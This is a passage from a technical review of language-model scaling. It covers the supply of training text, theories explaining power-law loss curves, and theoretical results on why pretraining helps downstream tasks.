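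Whether this carries over to frontier models is uncertain. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays about the same as the corpus grows, but frontier corpora are some ten thousand times larger. A better-tested result came from further training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. Smaller gains may also add up. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated that randomly masking some of the input during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text.

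### Choosing text instead of adding it

Returns on data are poor under a power law partly because a good model learns little from most new examples. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, worked this out for a perceptron, a simple classifier that learns a flat boundary between two classes. As the boundary gets more accurate, fewer random examples fall in the narrow region where the classification is still uncertain. If a developer trains only on examples near the boundary, each one remains informative, and error can fall exponentially with the number of examples. Each halving of the error would then take a fixed number of additional examples, such as a thousand, whereas under a power law it takes a fixed multiple of all the data so far.

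As the pool grows, the developer has to keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the examples, or improvement slows back to a power law. When there is little data to begin with, it is better to keep the easy examples than the hard ones. Selection also needs a good measure of difficulty, and most of the existing measures that Sorscher and colleagues tried did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did see faster-than-power-law improvement when they trained image classifiers on selected data.

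The exponential applies only to the examples the model trains on, and the pool they are selected from has to grow even faster. Selection therefore saves compute when text is plentiful but helps less when it is scarce. Results for language have also been modest. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites one study in which pruning helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another in which selection was worth about 20% more data. Cleaning text can still change the scaling curve. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a corpus to measure how removing duplicates, filtering, and rewriting text with a model affect the curve.

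### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on such text can make a model worse. Suppose a phrase accounts for one in a million of the phrases people write, and a model learns this frequency exactly. If the model then generates a million phrases, there is a 37% chance that this one never appears. In that case, a second model trained only on that output would have no examples of the phrase, and neither would the models after it. Over several generations of models, the rare parts of the language disappear and the output becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

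Keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this. Kim and colleagues generated text with a 300-million-parameter model, then trained a new model of the same size on the generated and real text together. The new model outperformed the first and roughly matched the 3.43 limit, even though the first had been trained only on the original corpus. The new model probably acts like a small ensemble, combining what the first model learned with what it learns from its own random start. So generated text can help a model get more out of a corpus, but it can't supply facts that the corpus lacks.

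Checking a model's output adds information the model didn't have. A program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, and the developer can train on only the attempts that pass. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, and were less sure about ordinary prose, which has no such test.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the stock of text starts with Google's index of the web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the index holds 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of this, once duplicates were removed, was good enough for training, and multiplied the result by up to five because models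 can train on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

*A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, gives the amount of useful public human text as 300 trillion tokens. Forecasters sometimes misread this figure, which already includes repeated passes over the same text. Multiplying it by four to account for four passes counts the repetition twice.

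Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text by combining two estimates, one from the past growth of training sets (2.4-fold a year, from about 10 trillion tokens) and one from expected compute at 20 tokens per parameter. In the median case, demand reaches supply in 2028, at about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Training smaller models on more text makes the date earlier, 2027 at five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter and 2025 at a hundred times.

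In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The forecast has been revised once since then, after two findings raised the estimate of usable text. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training text than books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text did less harm to training than expected, which raised it another two- to fivefold.

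New methods could delay the exhaustion of fresh text again, but rapid growth in demand limits the delay. If the full 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency held at the frontier, it would delay exhaustion by 1.9 years if demand grew 2.4-fold a year, and by 1.3 years if it grew 3.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for language datasets. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media might add another year and a half, but using them would seriously compromise privacy. Developers could also keep enlarging models on a fixed corpus, which could give gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold more compute before levelling off.

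### Whether developers have hit the limit

People still use the 2024 estimate of the stock of text. The reports from April to November 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* deal mostly with chips, data centres and spending, and none revises that estimate.

By that estimate, text in general had not run out by late 2026. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations, more than most of that year's Claude models used, needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, it needs about 180 trillion, which is within the effective stock but probably requires repeating the good text. Loss was also still improving. Cotra and Denain describe a recent acceleration in the improvement of OpenAI's pretraining losses, though those were measured on code.

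Some kinds of text are already scarce. Lovelace and colleagues report that repeating data is common, and that collections of mathematics, code and text in less common languages are often far smaller than a developer's compute could use. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the 1.3% share also holds for tokens, the indexed web has about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than half of what the $10^{26}$ run above would need. Chinese developers can also train on English, but English text is a poor source for Chinese law or local news.

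Reinforcement learning has eased the pressure on the supply of fresh text by giving developers another way to use compute, one that needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more web pages. willdepue calls it a reprieve. Those tasks may run short next. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

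## Why loss follows a power law

A power law that fits past training runs might still bend at the next tenfold increase in compute. Knowing what produces the law would help forecasters judge how far it should hold and what could change its slope. Researchers disagree about whether the slope comes from the text, the network or the training process, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) still describes the origins of the power laws as debated. The exponents to explain are those of the refitted Chinchilla formula, about 0.35 for parameters ($\alpha$) and 0.37 for tokens ($\beta$).

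### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but photographs of one face differ in far fewer ways, such as the angle and the lighting. They lie on a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) assumes that a trained network maps its inputs onto such a surface with $d$ dimensions. The network then divides the surface into small cells and makes a simple approximation in each.

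If each cell has side $\epsilon$, covering the surface takes about $\epsilon^{-d}$ cells. A network with $N$ parameters can adjust about $N$ cells independently, so $\epsilon$ shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and a smooth curve departs from a flat piece by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$. The loss grows as the square of a small error, which gives

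$$L - E \propto \epsilon^4 \propto N^{-4/d}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{4}{d}$$

With ten dimensions, halving the side of every cell takes 1,024 times the parameters and divides the reducible loss by 16. With forty dimensions, the same improvement takes about a trillion times the parameters. Even a huge increase in $N$ therefore shrinks the cells only modestly, which would explain why the power law covers so many orders of magnitude.

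Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks, and controlled $d$ by choosing the teachers' number of inputs. They measured $d$ separately, using the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last layer, and found it was close to $4/\alpha$.

The theory fitted language less well. The 2020 exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model. This is consistent with the theory, which only requires $\alpha$ to be at least $4/d$ because a function with simple structure is easier to learn. If the function splits into independent parts, for example, only the part with the most dimensions counts. But a lower bound doesn't predict the exponent for language. When the fit includes an irreducible loss, an $\alpha$ of 0.35 implies only 11 dimensions,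 which is even further from the measured value.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to data. Random training points on the surface lie about $D^{-1/d}$ apart, so $\beta$ should also be about $4/d$. They found that merging the labels of an image collection into broader classes did not change the exponents, while changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect, as expected if the inputs determine the slope. On standard image collections, though, it was unclear how well the exponent matched the measured dimension.

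"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" calls this kind of scaling resolution-limited and distinguishes it from variance-limited scaling, whose exponent doesn't depend on the shape of the data. If a developer keeps the model at one size and adds text, the loss approaches the best value that model can reach. The remaining gap shrinks as $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of examples, because the sampling error in an average over $D$ examples has a variance proportional to $1/D$. If the data is fixed and the network is widened instead, the loss again approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks as one over the width. An exponent of 1 is therefore little evidence about the structure of the text.

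*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers resolution-limited scaling the better guide to future capabilities, because developers keep increasing both data and parameters. Variance-limited scaling may matter more if developers run out of text. Both kinds of scaling can occur together, as in the linear models of *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), where the scarce resource has an exponent that depends on the data and the plentiful one has an exponent of 1.

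### Power-law spectra in linear models

A linear model multiplies each of a fixed list of features by a weight and adds up the results, which makes it simple enough to solve exactly. Any data set has independent patterns of variation, some strong and some weak. Sorting their strengths from largest to smallest gives the spectrum of the data. Suppose that the strength of pattern $i$ is $i^{-(1+s)}$, so that $s$ measures how quickly the patterns weaken. A model with $N$ parameters can capture the $N$ strongest patterns at best, and its loss is the sum of the rest:

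$$L(N) \propto \sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+s)} \approx \int_N^{\infty} x^{-(1+s)}\,dx = \frac{N^{-s}}{s}$$

So $\alpha = s$, and Bahri and colleagues argue that $\beta = s$ as well. They also show that smooth features on a $d$-dimensional surface have a spectrum with $s$ proportional to $1/d$, so in linear models the surface and the spectrum are two ways to describe the same thing.

Others have solved richer versions of this model. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) worked with random features, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) modelled the course of training, and Paquette and colleagues (2024) derived the trade-offs for a fixed compute budget. The spectrum also leads to a power law in training time, which is the sum of many exponential curves with different rates. Under gradient descent, the error on each pattern decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to the pattern's strength. After time $t$, gradient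 descent has learned the patterns stronger than about $1/t$. There are roughly $t^{1/(1+s)}$ of them, and putting that number into the sum above gives a loss proportional to $t^{-s/(1+s)}$.

Language models are far from this setting because they learn their own features during training. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) comes somewhat closer with a solvable model that predicts each token from the one before it. Token frequencies follow a power law, and random representations of limited width restrict what the model can store. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text, but a model with one token of context leaves out most of what makes language predictable.

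### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues (2023) applied the same sum to skills. They assumed that a network learns the most frequently needed skills first, and that the $k$-th most common skill in predicting text is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+s)}$. This is similar to Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $k$-th most common word in ordinary text is roughly proportional to $1/k$.

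Take $s = 0.35$, to match the fitted $\alpha$. Suppose that every token calls for one skill, that lacking it costs one nat, and that a model learns a skill after 100 examples. The most common skill then accounts for 29% of tokens, and the rest works out as follows:

| Skills learned | Tokens needing an unlearned skill | Reducible loss (nats) | Training tokens required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.5% | 0.165 | 170,000 |
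| 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.074 | 3.9 million |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 0.033 | 87 million |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 1.9 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned reduces the loss to about 45% of its previous value, so the loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.35. The curve is smooth even though the model gains each skill all at once, because each rare skill lowers the loss only slightly. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to $N$, then $\alpha = s = 0.35$.

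The exponent for data is lower because rarer skills take more text to learn. The 1,000th skill is 22 times rarer than the 100th, so learning it takes 22 times as much text. In general, the data exponent is $\beta = s/(1+s)$, which is 0.26 here. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) restates this result.

This account requires $\beta$ to be smaller than $\alpha$, which can be tested without a list of skills. The original Chinchilla constants ($\beta = 0.285$ and $\alpha = 0.339$) roughly follow the predicted pattern. The refitted constants don't, because $\beta$ is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, well above the predicted 0.26. Dębowski notes that estimates of both exponents vary hugely between studies, and doubts that theory can explain all of that variation.

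### Crowded features in narrow layers

In the skills account, a network either has a skill or lacks it, but real language models seem to store information in a less clear-cut way. A model's width, $w$, is how many numbers it uses to represent a token internally. A space with $w$ dimensions can contain at most $w$ mutually perpendicular directions, but models a few thousand numbers wide represent more than fifty thousand different tokens, and presumably many concepts too. This is possible because the directions for these features overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

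Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a long list of features into $w$ numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept only the most frequent features, and the exponent in width was about $s$, as in the skills account. With a lot of overlap, it kept all the features, and the loss fell as $1/w$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that weren't power laws.

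The loss from interference falls as $1/w$ because it grows as the square of the overlap between directions. When a space of $w$ dimensions holds many more than $w$ directions, the typical overlap between two of them is about $1/\sqrt{w}$. At a width of 1,000 the typical overlap is 0.032. At 4,000 it is 0.016, so the interference loss is a quarter as large. The rule fails when a few features are extremely common, and the exponent then rises to about $2s$.

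Liu and colleagues found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token directions in the output layer also shrank roughly as $1/w$. But models in these families get deeper as they get wider, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that the measurements concern the output layer and don't identify what drives the whole network's loss. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or feature frequencies.

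Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add terms for depth (the number of layers, $\ell$) and training time ($\tau$, the number of updates weighted by the learning rate):

$$L = E + \frac{c_w}{w} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

The depth term is based on the assumption that layers make similar small corrections, so adding layers averages out their errors. The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax gives a token a probability near 1 only if its score is far above the others. As the probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks and learning slows as a power law.

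The number of parameters is about $12w^2\ell$, and the best shape keeps $w$ and $\ell$ in a fixed ratio, so both grow as $N^{1/3}$. In single-pass training, $\tau$ is roughly proportional to $D$. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1/3, and the reducible loss falls as $C^{-1/6}$ when compute is split optimally. These exponents are close to the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu fitted the exponents to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth estimate is imprecise, and the data exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3.

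Predicting the correct exponent doesn't prove that a theory has the right mechanism. Liu attributes the exponent of 1/3 to the softmax in the output layer. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* also finds an exponent of 1/3 in toy models with a softmax layer. In real language models, however, it finds the matching growth of scores in some attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to use, but not in the output layer.

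### More text, longer usable context

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate $\beta$ from two measurable properties of a text collection, without fitting any constants. They assume the model has enough parameters and compute for its performance to be limited only by the amount of training text. They propose that a model can learn only how nearby tokens are related from a small corpus, but can learn relations across longer distances from a larger one. It can then use more context, which makes the next token easier to predict.

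**Context and entropy.** Let $H_n$ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the $n$ tokens before it, which is the loss of a perfect predictor with that much context. They assume that it falls towards its limit as a power law:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The limit $H_\infty$ is the irreducible loss.

**Correlations.** For two tokens $n$ places apart, compare how often each pair of vocabulary entries $a$ and $b$ occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

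$$C_{ab}(n) = P(x_i = a,\ x_{i+n} = b) - P(x_i = a)\,P(x_{i+n} = b)$$

This is a large table with one entry for each pair. Its largest singular value, written $\lVert C(n) \rVert$, measures the strength of the strongest pattern in the table. They assume this value also falls as a power law, $\lVert C(n) \rVert \propto n^{-\kappa}$.

**The horizon.** With $D$ tokens of text, chance fluctuations in the table have a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ stands out from this noise only if $n^{-\kappa}$ exceeds roughly $D^{-1/2}$. The text needed to detect it, $D_n$, and the longest distance usable with $D$ tokens, $n^*$, are therefore

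$$D_n \propto n^{2\kappa}, \qquad n^*(D) \propto D^{1/(2\kappa)}$$

**The loss.** Let $L_n$ be the model's loss when it sees $n$ earlier tokens, and let $\Delta_n = L_n - L_{n-1}$ be the change from seeing one more. The overall loss is the average of $L_n$ over all context lengths up to the maximum $T$, which can be rewritten as

$$L = L_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{T} \frac{T-n+1}{T}\,\Delta_n$$

The model learns plain token frequencies quickly, so $L_0 \approx H_0$. Beyond the horizon, extra context doesn't help and $\Delta_n \approx 0$. Within it, $\Delta_n = (H_n - H_{n-1}) + R_n$, where $R_n$ is the part of the possible gain that the model still misses. If the horizon is much shorter than $T$, the fraction in front is close to 1. The entropy differences then cancel in a chain, leaving

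$$L(D) \approx H_{n^*} + \sum_{n=1}^{n^*} R_n(D)$$

The first term is the cost of a limited horizon. Substituting $n^*$ into the entropy law gives

$$H_{n^*} - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

The second term is the cost of using the available context imperfectly. Suppose that once $D$ passes $D_n$, the missing share of the gain at distance $n$ shrinks as $(D_n/D)^{\delta}$. The full gain at that distance, $H_{n-1} - H_n$, is proportional to $n^{-\gamma-1}$, so

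$$\sum_{n=1}^{n^*} R_n \propto D^{-\delta} \sum_{n=1}^{n^*} n^{2\kappa\delta - \gamma - 1}$$

If $\delta$ is greater than $\gamma/(2\kappa)$, the largest distances dominate the sum, which grows as $(n^*)^{2\kappa\delta-\gamma}$, or $D^{\delta - \gamma/(2\kappa)}$. Multiplying by $D^{-\delta}$ gives $D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$ again, so both terms fall at the same rate. If $\delta$ is smaller, the sum levels off and the second term falls only as $D^{-\delta}$, which then sets the pace. So when the model learns quickly within its horizon,

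$$\beta = \frac{\gamma}{2\kappa}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks not to meet this fast-learning condition. In their theory, the text alone determines the slope for any network that does meet it.

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They got $\kappa$ by counting token pairs. Counting every long context is impossible, so they estimated $\gamma$ from how the loss of well-trained models fell as the context grew. Then they trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of text:

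| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\kappa$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\beta$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| $\beta$ fitted to trained models, first eight points (95% interval) | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable context requires 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the reducible loss. The fitted slope falls as the fit includes more points, to between 0.149 and 0.175 with twelve points, but this range still overlaps with the prediction.

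A stricter test uses the loss curves for each context length. According to the theory, multiplying $L_n$ by $n^{\gamma}$ and dividing $D$ by $n^{2\kappa}$ should put them all on one curve, and it did on both collections. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, though, a $\kappa$ of about 0.65 worked better than the measured 0.88. The curves for contexts of up to 12 tokens also fell faster than the overall loss, as the fast-learning condition requires.

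The tested horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while frontier models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. If $\kappa$ kept its TinyStories value, 100,000 times as much text would extend a 30-token horizon to about 20,000 tokens. But $\kappa$ may not stay constant. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the estimate of $\gamma$ comes from the first three points of a curve.

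Both predicted exponents are also far below Chinchilla's. Liu and Gore suggest that these exponents describe early training, when the model still spreads probability over many tokens, and that loss follows a steeper law later. The experiments also measure different things. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of text and used as much compute as necessary, while in single-pass runs like Chinchilla's, more tokens also mean more updates.

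### Power laws without power-law data

The explanations based on the spectrum, skills and usable context all derive the loss's power law from one already in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested data without one. They joined about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a random neighbour. Most points have a similar number of neighbours, and correlations along the sequence decay exponentially, so the data contain no power law. The loss of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed one. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential, with a squared error nearly 7 times smaller for scaling with parameters and 24 times smaller for scaling with data.

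Barkeshli and colleagues then made the sequences progressively more like real language, using two-layer transformers throughout:

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, no power laws | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from English word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
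| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The first row shows that a scaling law can arise without power-law data. The exponent near 1 for parameters might just be variance-limited scaling, but that can't explain the exponent of 0.75 for data, since counting the steps would give 1. The lower rows count against the opposite view, that exponents are fixed whatever the data, because the slope for parameters halves as the sequences become more like language.

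These experiments are small, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the exponents depend on the range of points in the fit. The optimiser also matters. They suggest that a perfect search over training methods might eliminate the power law in model size, because small models often fail to learn things they could represent. They also say that power laws might develop inside the network even when the data have none.

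Dębowski asks how much follows from Zipf's law alone. In his simplest example, each token names a fact and gives its value, which is one random bit. The frequencies of the facts follow Zipf's law, so some are common and most are rare. The number of different facts in $t$ tokens then grows as $t^h$, with $h$ below 1 (Heaps' law), so the rate of new facts falls as $t^{-(1-h)}$. No reader can predict the value of a new fact better than chance. After $t$ tokens, the entropy per token therefore stays above its floor by at least an amount proportional to $t^{-(1-h)}$, which is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis. The loss of any model trained on those tokens must exceed the floor by at least as much.

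The result is a ceiling on each exponent:

$$\beta \le 1-h, \qquad \alpha \le \frac{1-h}{h}$$

Estimates from text compression put $h$ at about 0.8, which gives ceilings of 0.20 for the data exponent and 0.25 for the parameter exponent. The exponents from 2020 are below these ceilings, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents are above them. A $\beta$ of 0.366 would require $h$ to be at most 0.63. Either the text in those runs has a lower $h$ than the compression estimates, or the theorem's conditions don't hold. For instance, the theorem uses the worst-case stretch of later text, and Dębowski regards its treatment of compute as its weaker part. The exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict, 0.185 and 0.141, are consistent with the theorem. Their $\gamma$ corresponds to $1-h$, which sets the ceilings at 0.325 and 0.265.

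### Telling the theories apart

Since most of these theories can produce an exponent somewhere near the observed ones, a better test is how the exponents relate to each other and what changes them:

| Explanation | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | What should change the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional surface | about $4/d$ | about $4/d$ | data with a different dimension |
| Spectrum of a linear model | $s$ | $s$ | data with a different spectrum |
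| Skills by frequency | $s$ | $s/(1+s)$ | a different mix of skills |
| Crowding, averaging and softmax | 1/3 | 1/3 | a different kind of network |
| Longer usable context | no prediction | $\gamma/(2\kappa)$ | text with different correlations |

The most direct experiment is to train the same network on different kinds of text. If Liu and Gore are right, the choice of text should affect the height of the loss curve but not its slope. The results on TinyStories and WikiText count against this prediction at small scale, because the fitted intervals in the table above don't overlap. Liu and Gore would reply that those models were still in the early regime. Training well past that regime on both datasets would test this reply, since both slopes should converge on 1/3 if they are right.

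Changing the network while keeping the text fixed tests whether the slope depends on the network. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that two quite different networks had nearly the same slope on word prediction, which fits the data-based theories. The result is also consistent with Liu and Gore's theory if both networks used softmax and crowded their features. On web text, Barkeshli and colleagues measured an exponent for parameters of 0.35 with one training recipe and 0.50 with another, although the recipes also differed in context length and batch size.

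Liu and Gore argue that training is limited by the number of updates rather than the supply of new text, so reusing a large and varied corpus should keep lowering the loss. This fits the finding that four passes over a corpus are nearly as good as fresh text. It fits less well with the finding that models overfit after more passes, unless the corpora in those experiments were too small.

### What a forecaster gains

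The theories give some reason to expect the slope to persist, but the point at which it could change differs between them. On the surface account, the range of the power law grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for language it should be very long. The slope could still flatten if the surface has some thickness, like a pancake, that only very large models can resolve. On the usable-context account, the slope holds until the horizon reaches the context window or the correlations start to decay differently. Liu expects the width, depth and time terms to keep shrinking at every finite scale. None of these arguments has been tested at frontier scale.

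The value of $\beta$ has a large effect on long extrapolations. With the refitted compute exponent of 0.178, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44% of the reducible loss. If $\beta$ were 0.141, as predicted for WikiText, and $\alpha$ stayed at 0.348, the compute exponent would be 0.10 and 63% would remain.

Changing the architecture might also make the slope steeper. Liu speculates that layers that build on each other's outputs, instead of averaging out errors, could raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5. Adding a faster way to narrow down the likely next tokens could raise it to 1/2 at best. Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute instead of 64. No one has built such a model, and Liu is less confident about the second change.

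Forecasters who count research progress as effective compute multiply compute by a single efficiency factor. This works only if better methods shift the loss curve without changing its slope. Liu and Gore's theory implies that most improvements do this, and they cite Muon, a recent optimiser that sped up training by a roughly constant factor and left the exponent about the same. If a new method instead raised the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/5, the efficiency gain would grow by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute, so a gain measured on small models would understate the gain on large ones.

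## Proofs that pretraining helps with later tasks

Scaling laws predict loss, but forecasters want to know what a model will be able to do. A model sees no labels for later tasks during pretraining, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, yet pretraining makes many of these tasks easy. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) ran sentences from film reviews through a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and took the 768 numbers it used to represent each sentence. They then trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It was 87.5% accurate. Retraining the whole network on the labels raised accuracy only to 91.4%.

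A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on fixed features. If a probe predicts labels accurately, the features already encode the label in a simple form, and a few labelled examples may be enough to learn the probe's weights.

No theorem can show that pretraining helps with every task. If someone labelled reviews by tossing a coin, no amount of pretraining would help a model predict the labels. A proof therefore has to assume some link between the pretraining objective and the task, and the main results differ in the link they assume.

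### Learning from pairs that belong together

For contrastive training, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assumed that the data come from hidden classes, such as "dog" or "tree". Each training pair consists of two independent draws from one class, and the later task is to tell these same classes apart. The contrastive loss is low when an item's representation is more similar to its partner's than to that of a random item. With unlimited training data,

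$$L_{\text{task}} \le \frac{L_{\text{con}} - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, $c$ is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss on telling two classes apart. With 100 equally common classes, $c$ is 0.01, so if the contrastive loss is 0.10, the task loss is at most 0.091.

The proof uses a classifier that compares an item with the average representation of each class. Contrastive training makes the same comparison with one random member of each class in place of the average, and replacing that member with the average cannot raise the loss. The terms with $c$ correct for cases where the random item comes from the same class as the pair.

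To test this, Arora and colleagues treated 3,029 Wikipedia articles as classes and trained on pairs of sentences from the same article. The averaging classifier told two articles apart with 97.7% accuracy, as high as with a network trained on labels. It reached 96.9% with only five labelled sentences per article. On small photographs in 100 categories, it told two categories apart with 92.0% accuracy, against 95.9% with labels. Accuracy fell to 36.9%, against 69.9% with labels, when it had to choose among all 100 categories, a task the theorem doesn't cover. The training pairs in these experiments came from known classes, so the main assumption was true by design.

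Contrastive training can also fail to select a good representation. Suppose a representation separates two classes perfectly along one direction but varies widely along another that is unrelated to class. The irrelevant variation raises the contrastive loss, and a useless representation that maps every input to zero can have a lower loss.

Independent draws are a poor model of how developers usually make pairs. Two crops of one photograph show the same dog in the same lighting, so they are far more alike than two random dog pictures. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces independence with an assumption about chains of similar images. Among all possible crops and recolourings of all possible photographs, two are linked if the same photograph could produce both. Images of two very different French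 bulldogs have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them, while hardly any links run between dogs and cats.

They used a slightly modified contrastive loss,

$$L(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation, $x^+$ is another version of the same photograph and $x^-$ is a version of a random one. Minimising this loss amounts to spectral clustering, an older method that finds the clusters in a network of links. Up to constants and logarithms, the error of a linear probe is then at most

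$$\frac{\mu}{\rho^2}$$

The numerator, $\mu$, is how often a classifier would misidentify an image's class given only the altered version, which is small if few links cross between classes. $\rho$ measures how hard the clusters are to split. If there are $m$ clusters, then however the images are divided into $m+1$ parts, at least one part has a share $\rho$ or more of its links leading outside. With $\mu = 0.0001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the ratio is 1%.

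The representation needs more than twice as many dimensions as there are clusters, and the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The clusters can be finer than the task's classes. For example, if each breed forms its own cluster, a probe can still learn to tell dogs from cats.

### Predicting a hidden part of the input

Other methods train a network to reconstruct something missing, such as the colours of a black-and-white photograph. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, give the example of sorting landscapes into desert, forest and sea. Let $X_1$ be the grey picture, $X_2$ its colour and $Y$ the label. They first assume conditional independence: for someone who knows the label, the grey picture contains no further information about the colour. The best prediction of the colour is then a mixture of the classes' average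 colours:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] = \sum_y P(Y = y \mid X_1)\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid Y = y]$$

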